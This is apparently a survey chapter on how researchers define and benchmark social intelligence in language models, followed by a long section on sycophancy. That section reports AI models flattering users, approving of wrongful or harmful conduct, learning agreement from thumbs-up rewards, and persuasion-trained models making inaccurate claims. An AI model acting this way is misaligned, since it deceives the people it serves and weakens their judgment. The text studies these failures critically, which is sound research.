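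The situational part is the main novelty. Vernon included knowledge of social matters, and Weis and Süß included social knowledge, but neither made awareness of the situation one of three main parts. Its contents resemble the social factors that Hovy and Yang listed as information an NLP system needs. Li and colleagues treat awareness of these factors as an ability, which is an improvement because a system can have the information without understanding it.

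This ability is hard to test on its own, however. A chatbot that knows about the week of arguments but still takes "Fine" literally lacks the awareness. One that reads "Fine" differently because of the arguments has also worked out the partner's feelings, which is cognitive intelligence. Li and colleagues accept that the three parts overlap and influence each other.

Li and colleagues support this mutual influence by citing the psychologist Albert Bandura, whose theory describes how people's thoughts, behavior and surroundings affect one another. The theory is a reason to study context, but because surroundings are not an ability, it is not a reason to count awareness of context as a separate intelligence. Li and colleagues also cite Kosmitzki and John as evidence that the three parts cover the whole of social intelligence. Kosmitzki and John's list of components does include something for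 each part, but their data support the division into these parts less well. Understanding people and dealing with people formed one factor, while social influence, which Li and colleagues count as behavioral, formed another.

### Sorting 480 datasets

To find out what NLP researchers had been measuring, Li and colleagues searched the ACL Anthology, the main archive of NLP papers, from January 2001 to October 2023. They looked for titles and abstracts with one keyword suggesting a new dataset, such as "corpus", and another suggesting a social topic, such as "empathy" or "stance". They then removed surveys and irrelevant papers by hand, which left 480 datasets.

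Two of the authors labeled each dataset by its main focus. If researchers had collected conversations only to study how well software recognizes intent, for example, the dataset counted as cognitive, although it consisted of people interacting. The two annotators' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.86 for cognitive, 0.80 for situational and 0.87 for behavioral intelligence. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

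κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two people each labeled 64 percent of papers "cognitive" at random, they would agree on about 54 percent of them (.64² + .36²), so a kappa of 0.86 requires agreement on about 94 percent. Agreement this high means that the two annotators understood the categories in the same way, but it doesn't show that the categories divide social intelligence correctly.

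| Main focus | Share of datasets | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | 64.2% | 308 |
| Behavioral | 22.7% | 109 |
| Situational | 3.8% | 18 |
| More than one | 9.4% | 45 |

The shortage of situational datasets is partly due to labeling each dataset by its main focus. Researchers usually study context to interpret something else, such as whether a remark is a joke, and that is then likely to be the main focus. The boundary of the situational category is also unclear. Li and colleagues use SocialIQa to test situational intelligence, but many of its questions are about what people want or feel, which seems closer to intents and emotions.

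Li and colleagues searched a single archive by keyword, so they would have missed SOTOPIA, which appeared at a machine learning conference, and the video benchmark Social-IQ, which appeared at a computer vision conference. They acknowledge that their library is incomplete and that its proportions describe NLP rather than AI as a whole. The keywords probably did not cause the shortage, since they included "norm", "culture" and "moral" as well as "emotion" and "opinion".

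Other findings depend less on how the annotators assigned the three labels. Of the 480 datasets, 62.5 percent used English, and 97.9 percent did not specify whose culture they represented. Only 18.4 percent of the interactive datasets involved more than two people. A model trained on these datasets would have had little chance to learn how manners differ between countries, or how to tell one colleague something without embarrassing another.

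### GPT-4 against three crowdworkers

Li and colleagues also tested GPT-4, Claude 2 and a small version of Llama 2, all from 2023. For each of several abilities, they chose a simple dataset and a more difficult one, and sampled 100 to 150 items from each. Three crowdworkers answered every item to provide a human standard. The table gives some of the scores on F1, the 100-point measure described earlier.

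| Task | Average crowdworker | Best human score | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain intent (what a user is asking for) | 82.5 | 97.5 | 95.0 |
| Intended sarcasm | 64.8 | 90.9 | 67.3 |
| SocialIQa | 55.8 | 80.0 | 70.8 |
| Social norms | 52.2 | 71.7 | 60.8 |
| Moral exceptions | 44.8 | 93.2 | 50.0 |
| Offense in context | 73.6 | 95.0 | 89.2 |

GPT-4 was nearly perfect when people said what they wanted, and much worse when they meant the opposite of what they said. It did worst on moral exceptions, which concern when people think it is acceptable to break a rule. An example would be a customer who has already bought soup and cuts the line to ask for a missing spoon. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), which discusses this test, describes human morality as guided by rules but not bound by them. The test's creators found that models predicted people's judgments better when told to consider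 the rule's purpose and what else is at stake.

However, the human scores are a poor standard. People who checked SocialIQa for its creators agreed with the answer key 84 to 87 percent of the time, while these crowdworkers averaged 55.8. The two measures are not identical, but such a large gap suggests that some crowdworkers were careless or confused. GPT-4's higher score is therefore weak evidence that it had better social judgment than an ordinary person who was paying attention.

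The best human score of 93.2 on moral exceptions is also hard to interpret. If one person scored 93.2 and all three averaged 44.8, the other two averaged 20.6, far worse than guessing on a yes-or-no question. More likely, "best" means the best of the three answers to each item, or the score of someone who answered only a few items. But the best of three random answers to a yes-or-no question would be right 87.5 percent of the time (1 − .5³). GPT-4 did badly on this task, but it is uncertain how far it was from a good human judge.

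For behavioral intelligence, crowdworkers compared model-written replies with the human replies in the datasets. They preferred GPT-4's replies in 78.5 to 97.8 percent of comparisons, depending on the task. Li and colleagues define behavioral intelligence as reaching social goals, but these comparisons measure which reply reads better. In the persuasion tasks, for example, crowdworkers picked the more persuasive text, and a text could be chosen without changing anyone's mind.

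### How newer models do

Later studies use different tests, so they do not show exactly how much models have improved at sarcasm or moral exceptions. The closest follow-up, *PerSo* (Zamani, Esfahanian and colleagues, 2026), adopts the cognitive and behavioral parts of Li's scheme but leaves out the situational part. It uses 200 discussions from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. In each discussion, one reply had changed the poster's mind and another had not. Models had to pick the successful reply and predict the belief, emotion and intent the poster would express after reading each reply.

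| Task | Average person | Best person | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting belief | 70.0% | 85.0% | 83.0% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) |
| Predicting emotion | 60.0% | 65.0% | 59.0% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) |
| Predicting intent | 72.5% | 85.0% | 80.5% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) |
| Picking the persuasive reply | 60.0% | 75.0% | 76.0% (Qwen3.5-397B) |

Here a real person decided whether the persuasion worked, which is a better standard than a judge's preference. The human scores come from only three computer science students, who answered 20 of the persuasion questions, so a single question was worth five percentage points. Successful replies were also 56 percent longer on average than unsuccessful ones, so a model could do fairly well by favoring longer replies. But the ranking of the models hardly changed when Zamani and colleagues removed the pairs with the largest differences in length.

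The three students also filled in the Tromsø questionnaire, and they ranked in the same order on its social skills scale as they did at picking persuasive replies. Zamani and colleagues call this preliminary evidence that the task measures what it should, but with only three people, two unrelated rankings would match by chance one time in six.

Picking a good reply is easier than writing one. *SI-Bench* (Huang, Zhao and Gao, 2025) used real conversations from a social networking app and found that the best models beat a human expert at reasoning about complex social situations but wrote worse replies than people did. GPT-4, by contrast, easily won the crowdworkers' comparisons. The results may differ because replies in real conversations are harder to beat than those people write for a dataset.

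Recent models are roughly level with ordinary people on norms and morals. Qi, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *NICE*, asked five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, to rank three responses to a social situation from best to worst. Guessing would give the right order 17 percent of the time. On moral and ethical questions, the models averaged 71.7 percent and a group of 14 Chinese adults averaged 73.2 percent. The models did much better than people on social responsibility (90.0 against 72.6 percent) and worse on communication (42.8 against 51.8 percent). There were 12 communication questions, so that gap is about one question.

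One of those questions was about a first meeting. Ten of the 14 people ranked "bowing at 180 degrees" as the worst response, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 always put it second. GPT-5.5 explained that the bow was polite. Its explanation reflected the norm of showing respect but missed how absurd it would look to bend over until one's head was by one's shins.

### Six competencies

Mathur, Liang and Morency (2024), in *Advancing Social Intelligence in AI Agents*, start from a single psychological model. They take five competencies from Weis and Süß and add a sixth, social interaction. They say researchers developed the original model with construct validation, but the studies by Weis and Süß supported only some of the five as separate abilities.

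Some competencies also changed on the way from psychology to AI.

| Competency | In Weis and Süß | In Mathur, Liang and Morency |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Noticing social information quickly | Perceiving social information, such as tension in someone's posture |
| Memory | Storing and recalling social information | Much the same |
| Understanding, renamed "reasoning" | Interpreting what people say, do or show | Interpreting social cues and drawing inferences from them with common sense |
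| Knowledge | Know-how that people cannot put into words | Facts about social life, and norms |
| Creativity | Thinking of many interpretations or solutions | Reasoning about how a situation could have been different; "sometimes referred to as" theory of mind |
| Interaction | An outcome, not part of social intelligence | Engaging with others so that each side adjusts to the other |

The change to creativity matters most. Reasoning about alternatives is related to thinking of many interpretations, since both require imagining something other than the obvious. But theory of mind usually means working out what someone believes or feels, which often has one right answer. A child who knows that Sally will look in the basket has understood Sally without having to imagine other places she might look. The Sally-Anne task would therefore count as a test of creativity in the AI version, though it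 would test understanding in the original model.

*The Social Gaze of LLMs* adopts the six competencies but gives creativity yet another meaning, the ability to produce responses that are new and socially effective. A chatbot that finds an original way to make a nervous patient laugh would be creative by this definition, even if it had considered only one interpretation of the patient's mood. By 2026, Mathur and a different group of colleagues had dropped the word "creativity", and their newer list has perception, knowledge and memory, reasoning, theory of mind, and interaction.

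Weis and Süß treat behavior as a result of social intelligence, not a part of it, and adding interaction reverses that decision. Interaction also differs from Li's behavioral intelligence, which is about reaching goals. A salesman who wears customers down until they sign reaches his goal without adjusting to them. Two strangers who keep up a pleasant conversation on a train may have no goal beyond that.

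### What researchers build

*The Social Gaze of LLMs* shows which of the six competencies researchers try to build into systems that combine a language model with images, video or sound. It covers 176 papers from January 2021 to August 2025.

| Competency | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Perception | 100% |
| Knowledge | 97.7% |
| Reasoning | 95.5% |
| Memory | 69.5% |
| Interaction | 41.8% |
| Creativity | 18.1% |

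Perception scored 100 percent because the reviewers included only systems that process nonverbal cues, such as gaze or tone of voice. The low share for interaction is more informative. In 57 percent of the papers, the system only observes people, for example by analyzing a recording of a class, and it takes an active part in just 20 percent. Creativity is rare, at least in the sense of new and effective responses, but the percentage might be quite different if the reviewers had counted theory of mind as creativity.

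The figure for memory also needs careful interpretation. Only 8.5 percent of the papers deal with behavior over a long period, so most of these systems probably remember what someone said earlier in a session but not that the same person was upset last month.

Knowledge, which includes norms and social roles, appears in nearly all these papers, while Li and colleagues found that only 3.8 percent of datasets were mainly about the social situation. Both figures can be right. A system that helps analyze a classroom has to know what teachers and pupils normally do, so the reviewers counted it under knowledge as well as perception and reasoning. The same system might count only as cognitive if it were labeled by its main focus. The first figure could therefore be cited to argue that AI researchers nearly always include context, and the second to argue that they neglect it.

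### Definitions proposed in 2026

Researchers have continued to propose complete definitions, and several claim that theirs is the first. *SocialArena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) claims to provide the first systematic and comprehensive one. It defines social intelligence in language models as inferring one's own and others' mental states and behaving appropriately in context, while staying consistent in one's role. Psychologists had no reason to require role consistency, because people do not usually forget their role during an interaction, whereas language models sometimes do. But a model can stay in its role and still interact poorly with others, so consistency seems to be something a model needs before anyone can judge its social intelligence, rather than part of it.

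Wang and colleagues treat context as something the test maker varies, not as an ability. Their scenarios differ in features such as the number of people, the relationship between them and whether their interests conflict. Model rankings changed from one kind of scenario to another, so an overall score could mislead a company choosing a model for couples' counseling.

They also found that some models did much worse than others in social situations despite similar scores on science, coding and similar tests. They suggest that social intelligence is largely independent of problem solving. This would be the separation that psychologists have sought since Hunt, but a few pairs of models are weak evidence for it. Correlating social and academic scores across all 15 models they tested would be a better test.

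Qi and colleagues developed the framework in *NICE* more carefully. They combined eight psychological theories with reviews of AI research and interviews with ten experts, then had other experts rate and refine the result. The framework has four categories: understanding social information (cognition), acting on it (interaction), learning from the results (experience) and following social and moral rules (norm). These contain 11 dimensions, which divide into 34 abilities. The learning category is relevant when, for example, a user returns to say that the chatbot's suggested reply made things worse. However, the test consists of fixed written questions, so a model never has to learn from the consequences of its own advice.

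Qi and colleagues also address a weakness of Vernon's list, which did not specify how much each part should count. They asked nine experts to compare the parts in pairs and used the seven sets of judgments that were consistent enough. Social understanding received 22 percent of the weight, communication 16 percent and managing relationships only 5 percent. Weighting the scores did not change the order of the five models. Weighting might matter more for a model with very uneven abilities. Someone choosing a companion chatbot would presumably give managing relationships more than 5 percent.

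*ZenGen* defines social intelligence at three levels: what goes on in one mind, what happens between people, and the norms of the society around them. It divides these levels into 17 dimensions and 71 types of task. For each type, the researchers specified in advance what ability it tests, what evidence the story must contain, and what mistake a weak model will probably make. For example, a model that takes a hint literally is expected to choose a particular wrong answer. These specifications are much more precise than a label such as "situational intelligence".

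The 20 models averaged 54.9 percent on detecting norm violations, and the best reached 72 percent. About half of the questions in the whole test are rewritten versions that the researchers selected partly because models got them wrong, so the scores show that models still make these mistakes but don't measure how often they would make them in ordinary conversation.

*Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents* (Mathur, Liang and colleagues, 2026) asked 200 American adults what makes an AI system seem socially intelligent. The most common answers were handling the flow of a conversation (36 percent), communicating like a human (31.5 percent) and being aware of the current context (30 percent). Nearly a quarter mentioned being good at the task itself, which the researchers' definitions leave out. Users may reasonably feel that a chatbot that misunderstands a question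 about train times doesn't understand people either. About 64 percent agreed that current AI systems have social intelligence. Participants had read a short definition first, so their answers don't entirely reflect their own understanding of the term.

### One task under six schemes

Detecting offense in context is a good test of how the schemes differ, because the same words can be kind or insulting. "Did you do this all by yourself?" is praise when a father says it to his five-year-old, but when a manager says it to the only woman on an engineering team, it may suggest that she must have had help. The row for Li and colleagues gives their own classification of a dataset of this kind, and the other rows are based on applying each scheme's definitions to the task.

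| Scheme | Where the task belongs | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Cognitive and situational | The model must infer an intent from the context |
| Zamani and colleagues | Cognitive | Intents count, but context is not a separate ability |
| Mathur, Liang and Morency | Knowledge and reasoning | The model must know the stereotype and apply it |
| *SocialArena* | Mental state reasoning | This includes implied meanings; the context is part of the scenario |
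| *NICE* | Cognition or norm | Each question may test only one specific ability |
| *ZenGen* | Mentalizing or norms | Each type of task has one target ability |

The choice affects what people conclude from a score. Li and colleagues treat GPT-4's 89.2 on this task as evidence of situational intelligence, but under the scheme in *PerSo* it would be evidence only that the model can infer intents. Schemes that allow only one ability per question make a failure easier to label, but the label may be wrong. A model that classifies the manager's question as harmless may lack information about the stereotype of women and engineering, or it may have that information but fail to apply it to the question. To find out which, a researcher could ask the model about the stereotype separately, then repeat the manager's question with a male engineer and see whether the model's answer changes.

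## When being agreeable is taken for social intelligence

Moss and Hunt defined social intelligence as the ability to get along with others. A chatbot can get along with most people, at least for a while, by telling them they are right. Researchers call this sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of truth or the users' interests. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models discourage sycophancy, but in April 2025 the company released a version of ChatGPT that it withdrew within days because it was too sycophantic.

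### How ratings teach a model to agree

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains its models. A model first learns from a large amount of text, then from examples of good replies. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes replies to prompts, OpenAI scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether a reply is correct, safe and liked by users. If users tend to like replies that agree with them, agreement raises the score and the model learns to agree more, even if nobody asks for flattery.

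In an invented example, two replies are possible for a user whose partner wrote "Fine. Do what you want." Which one is chosen depends heavily on the weight given to each signal.

| Reply | Quality score | Share of users who give a thumbs-up |
|---|---|---|
| "Ask what is bothering them before you decide." | .80 | .55 |
| "You deserve this trip, and they're being controlling." | .60 | .85 |

If user ratings have weight *w* and quality has weight 1 − *w*, the first reply leads by .20 × (1 − *w*) − .30 × *w*, or .20 − .50*w*. It scores higher as long as ratings have less than 40 percent of the weight. At 30 percent, the scores are .725 and .675. At 50 percent, with the same replies and the same users, the scores are reversed and the training favors taking the user's side.

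In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Meng (2026) calls sycophancy a predictable by-product of rewards based on user preferences. Any company that trains on user ratings has to work against it.

### The update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI began releasing a new version of its GPT-4o model on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, and the rollback took about 24 hours. Some 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

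The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of memory, fresher data, and an extra reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It called this an early assessment and reported no comparison with a model trained without the thumbs-up signal, so it is uncertain how much that signal contributed. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

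Before its release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard question sets, but none of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. The company released it anyway because the small number of users who had tried it seemed to like it.

The trial with users was a poor safeguard because it relied partly on the same evidence as the training. OpenAI judges such trials by thumbs-up ratings, which of two replies people prefer, and how much they use the model. A model that had learned to earn approval would do well on these measures. Only the testers who had a bad feeling about the model were judging it by something other than whether it pleased people or passed tests written for a different problem.

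Afterwards, OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its launch process and promised to hold back a model for bad behavior even when its metrics looked good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and users' long-term satisfaction, and to let users choose among several personalities. The first two changes address the failure directly. Long-term satisfaction is a better target than a quick thumbs-up, but a user who was talked out of apologizing to a sister may remain satisfied with the chatbot for years. A choice of personalities could make matters worse if the people who most want flattery choose the most flattering one.

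The company also admitted that it had not focused on how many people now used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. Bad advice about a marriage can seem to work for a long time, whereas an overly agreeable answer about a spreadsheet formula will usually fail when the user tries it.

### How often models take the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, approved of what users had done or planned to do. One of the three sets of messages they used came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts where the community had judged the poster to be at fault.

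| Messages | Number | Approval by people | Average approval by models |
|---|---|---|---|
| General requests for advice | 3,027 | 39% | About 87% |
| Reddit posts by people judged in the wrong | 2,000 | 0%, by selection | 51% |
| Statements about harmful acts, such as faking a signature | 6,560 | – | 47% |

Cheng and colleagues report that models affirmed users "49% more often" than people did. The figure appears to be in percentage points, because it is the average of the gaps for the three sets, which were 48 for general advice, 51 and 47. The rates for the first and third sets count only replies that clearly approved or disapproved. For a typical model, only 885 of the 3,027 replies to requests for advice did so, and the affirmation rate of nearly nine in ten covers only those replies.

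The Reddit result is easier to interpret. The Decoder describes a post by someone who had hung their trash on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human answer was that visitors to a park without bins are expected to take their trash home. GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable" and said it was unfortunate that the park had no bins.

But strangers on Reddit may be the wrong comparison, since they have no reason to be gentle and many readers enjoy a harsh verdict. Cheng and colleagues found similar results when they used crowdworkers' judgments instead. In their reply to Meng, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, they say that the right comparison depends on the role people expect AI to play, and that they chose people with no stake in the conflict because users often see AI as neutral. It is still unclear whether a user's friends would have been more honest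 than the models. Friends may be kinder than strangers, but they also know the user's habits, and they may have a reason to be frank if they expect to hear about the same quarrel again.

### What agreement does to people

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, participants imagined themselves in a conflict where the community had judged them wrong, and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their conduct. In the third, participants talked with a model for eight turns about a conflict from their own lives. The table compares those who received approval with those who did not.

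| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with warm or neutral wording | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined conflict, with a reply labeled as human or AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

In the live chat, ratings for being right differed by about one point on a seven-point scale, and ratings for making amends by about half a point. These effects are modest, but they came from one short conversation. In their messages to the other person, 75 percent of participants who had received disapproving replies apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had received approving ones. The approving replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may partly explain the results.

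The experiments had no neutral condition, so some of the difference may come from disapproval making people more apologetic. The researchers say a neutral condition would have been hard to create because participants often took neutral replies as approval. In the live chats, the researchers heard only one side of each conflict, so some participants may have been right and justified in feeling surer of it.

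Participants in the experiments also rated the approving replies 9 to 15 percent higher in quality and said they were 13 percent more likely to come back for similar advice. A company that trained its model on those ratings would be teaching it to give approving replies.

Users often don't notice when a model is being agreeable, so they can't easily correct for it. The models seldom told people outright that they were right. In a case reported by Stanford (2026), a user had deceived their girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed. The model called this "unconventional" but said it seemed to come from a genuine desire to understand the relationship. Participants often described the approving models as "objective", "fair" or "honest".

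### Training a model to be warm

When ordinary people described social intelligence to Kosmitzki and John, they included warmth. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested the effects of training models for warmth in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite each in a warmer style while keeping its content. Then they trained five models, ranging from a small Llama to GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies and compared them with the original models on questions about facts, medicine and common falsehoods.

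On average, the warm models were wrong 7.4 percentage points more often. The paper's abstract mentions increases of 10 to 30 points, but the average increase was below 9 on each of the four tests. The gap changed when the researchers added a sentence about the user's feelings or beliefs, such as "I think the answer is London" after a question about the capital of France.

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
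|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and admiration for the model | 5.2 |
| The question and a wrong belief | 11.0 |
| The question, a wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model's score dropped on a test of general knowledge. They also refused harmful requests about as often. A company relying on those tests would have seen little wrong with the models.

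Training of any kind can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. Those models made about as many errors as the originals, or fewer, which is good evidence that the warm style caused the extra errors. But the warm style included "validating language" as well as empathy and informal wording, so some of the extra agreement may come from teaching the models to validate people, which is already close to agreeing with them.

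The cause also differs from the one OpenAI gave for its update, because no user rated anything in this experiment. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that warmth and agreement may go together in the text that models learn from, since people often soften the truth to spare someone's feelings. If so, a developer could produce some sycophancy without ratings, just by asking for a nicer tone.

### Warmth without agreement

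Other evidence suggests that warmth and honesty can be separated. In the first of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, half the replies were warm and humanlike and half were neutral and machinelike, and each style came in approving and disapproving versions. The style had no significant effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. Disagreement still had its effect when the reply was warm. So making a sycophantic chatbot colder would not solve the problem, because the harm came from the approval.

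Ibrahim and colleagues also found that instructing models to be warm, without retraining them, made them less accurate, though the effect was smaller and less consistent than with retraining. They propose training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as the replies of skilled therapists, but did not test this.

Some benefits of empathic replies are also well supported. In a 2024 study by Yidan Yin and colleagues, people who described a difficult situation felt more heard after a reply written by AI than after one written by a person, though less so if they were told it came from AI. Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person. Neither result shows that the replies gave good advice. But someone who has just lost a parent may need company more than advice, and a list of corrections would be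 a very bad reply.

A reply to the user with the angry partner can acknowledge that the message must have stung and still suggest that the partner may have a point. A model can be trained to reply this way only if the reward distinguishes sympathy for the user's feelings from approval of the user's conduct, and a thumbs-up does not distinguish between them.

### Persuading people

Thorndike's definition includes managing people, which often means changing their minds. A persuasive model may therefore do the opposite of a sycophantic one.

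In 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues published *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, a study of 76,977 people who each discussed politics with one of 19 language models. The researchers measured how far the conversations shifted people's opinions on 707 issues and checked the accuracy of more than 466,000 claims the models made. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51 percent more persuasive, and the choice of instructions made them up to 27 percent more persuasive. Using a larger model or tailoring the arguments to the individual made less difference.

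The most persuasive models worked mainly by supplying a lot of information. They could manage people's opinions, in Thorndike's sense, with little understanding of the particular person, which is surprising if persuasion is thought of as a social skill. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. Rewarding a model for changing minds would therefore also reward some false claims, much as rewarding it for approval would reward flattery.

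Persuasion can also help the person persuaded. In a 2024 study, Thomas Costello and colleagues had GPT-4 argue with people about a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief fell by about 20 percent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. A professional fact-checker examined a sample of the model's claims and found almost all of them true. Neither persuasiveness nor disagreement is therefore a good guide to whether a model is treating people well.

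### The states' lawsuits against OpenAI

Attorneys general have begun to treat agreeableness as possible evidence of wrongdoing. Harvey (2026) reports in *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* that 42 states demanded records from OpenAI in June 2026 about how it keeps users engaged and about sycophancy in ChatGPT. On October 14, eight states, including Iowa, Arizona and Montana, filed separate lawsuits against the company.

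The states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe when it was not. The alleged harms include encouraging delusions and paranoia, giving dangerous medical advice, and assisting or failing to discourage violence and suicide (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). The states cite ChatGPT's sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI was trying to manipulate users and make them dependent. Iowa alleges that ChatGPT pretends to be agreeable and compassionate while preying on vulnerable people (Levy, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, 2026). California filed its own suit in November, also over allegedly deceptive safety claims (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026).

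In a statement included in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), OpenAI replies that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and will keep adding safeguards with experts' help, though no system can be perfect. It also says it wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry.

The states' allegations differ from OpenAI's account of April 2025 mainly on intent. OpenAI described sycophancy as a side effect it failed to catch, whereas the states allege that it was part of an effort to keep people using the product. The danger to a user whose delusion a chatbot has encouraged is the same in both cases. The experiments show that a model could become sycophantic either way, but they cannot show what OpenAI's managers knew or wanted, which is why the company's internal records matter.

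### Is a skilled manipulator socially intelligent?

On one view, Thorndike's confidence man is socially intelligent but lacks a conscience, because social intelligence is an ability and people can use abilities badly. This view makes measurement easier, because researchers can test how well a model understands and influences people without first agreeing on what is good for them. It is also useful for safety, since a developer needs to know how well a model could manipulate people before deciding how to restrict it.

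A developer who accepts this answer cannot expect training for social intelligence to make a model trustworthy. If the reward is approval or a completed sale, another part of the training has to be strong enough to make the model honest. Counting honesty toward a total score may not be enough, as the lying car seller's average showed. A firmer method is to reject any reply that deceives or manipulates the user, however well it scores otherwise.

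The other answer is that social intelligence includes acting for the other person's good. Marlowe, Greenspan and the management consultant Karl Albrecht all included something moral in their definitions. *Investigating Perceptions of Social Intelligence in Simulated Human-Chatbot Interactions* (Mariacher, Schlögl and Monz, 2021) uses Albrecht's, which describes social intelligence as getting along with others and getting them to cooperate. A con man can do both very well, but Albrecht also required "nourishing" rather than "toxic" behavior, and his idea of authenticity includes honesty.

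This answer rules out the manipulator, but a developer who wants to reward it can't just ask users whether a chatbot was honest or kind. Mariacher and colleagues had 55 students rate 89 chatbot lines for authenticity, clarity and empathy. Authenticity ratings correlated with empathy ratings at .68 and with clarity ratings at .72, and lines written to be clear scored higher on authenticity than lines written to be authentic. The lines came from simple shopping and travel conversations, so the result may not apply to personal advice. But Cheng and colleagues had a similar result, in which participants called flattering models honest.

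The developer would have to check how people fare later, for example by asking the user after a week whether things with the partner had improved. That is slower and more expensive than counting thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and many users would never answer. The developer would also have to decide what counts as improvement. Cheng and colleagues treat willingness to make amends as good, and it usually is, but someone with an abusive partner may be better off leaving than apologizing. The partner also has interests but doesn't get to rate the chatbot.

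A model trained to act for people's good could also become overbearing. Someone who asks for help shortening an angry email may want only that, not a discussion of whether to send it. Respecting the request is usually part of treating the person well, so a reward for the user's good would have to penalize unwanted advice as well as flattery.

The two answers also lead to different scores on existing tests. SocialEval gives credit for reaching antisocial goals, which makes sense only under the first answer. Under the second, a model should get credit for refusing to ruin a rival's reputation, because refusing is the socially intelligent thing to do. Keeping AI a tool, as Shneiderman recommends, would not avoid the choice between the two answers, because users rate tools too, and a tool for writing persuasive messages can be trained to serve its user at the expense of everyone who reads the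 messages.

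## Why a precise and complete definition is hard to give for a machine

A researcher can settle whether a skilled manipulator counts as socially intelligent by choosing whether the definition requires honesty. Other obstacles remain either way. Some come from social life and affect tests of people just as much, while others arise because the test-taker is a machine.

### Facts that depend on how people see them

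Mathur and colleagues start from the philosopher John Searle's distinction between physical properties and what he called "perceiver-dependent" ones. A person has a height and a weight whatever anyone thinks, but friendship exists because people regard each other in a certain way. Telling someone that they are a close friend can help to make it true.

Rapport is another example. Suppose a doctor and a patient talk and then rate their rapport from 1 to 7. The doctor, who enjoyed the conversation, gives it a 6, but the patient felt rushed and gives it a 2. Three people who watch a recording see a lot of nodding and settle on 5. Researchers who train systems to detect rapport have usually relied on the observers' combined rating, which in this case is badly wrong about the patient. Averaging all three ratings gives 4.3, which doesn't describe how either the doctor or the patient felt.

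Psychologists have proposed measuring rapport by mutual attentiveness, positivity and coordination, but Mathur and colleagues point out that these are also ambiguous. Observers may also lack information. For example, a pause a tenth of a second longer than a speaker's usual pause can signal reluctance, but someone who has never met the speaker doesn't know how long they usually pause.

Searle held that claims about perceiver-dependent things can still be objectively true. A $20 bill is worth $20 only because people treat it that way, yet anyone who says it is worth $5 is mistaken. But banks and shops settle the value of the bill, and nothing comparable settles whether the doctor and the patient had rapport. Many other questions in tests of social intelligence concern a fact about one person, such as where Sally thinks the marble is. That fact can be hard to find out, but it doesn't depend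 on what observers think. The obstacle is therefore serious for rapport, rudeness and friendship, and much smaller for beliefs.

Mathur and colleagues want systems to track each participant's view separately and how it changes, since the participants also affect each other. Such a system would aim to predict a rapport rating of 6 for the doctor and 2 for the patient, and the clinic could act on the patient's rating. However, researchers have to collect ratings from both people, preferably more than once, and asking a patient to rate rapport every three minutes would probably reduce it.

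### Three answer keys and three winners

Test makers also have to choose whose answers count as correct. In *EQ-Bench*, Paech (2023) gives models 60 short, tense dialogues and asks them to rate how strongly a character feels each of four emotions. In one dialogue, Cecilia tells Brandon, an art critic, that his words can shatter lives and that he dissects art like a corpse. The model has to rate how offended, empathetic, confident and dismissive Brandon feels at the end.

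To score an answer, the program scales the four ratings so that they add up to 10, sums their differences from the answer key, and subtracts that sum from 10. Random answers score about 0.

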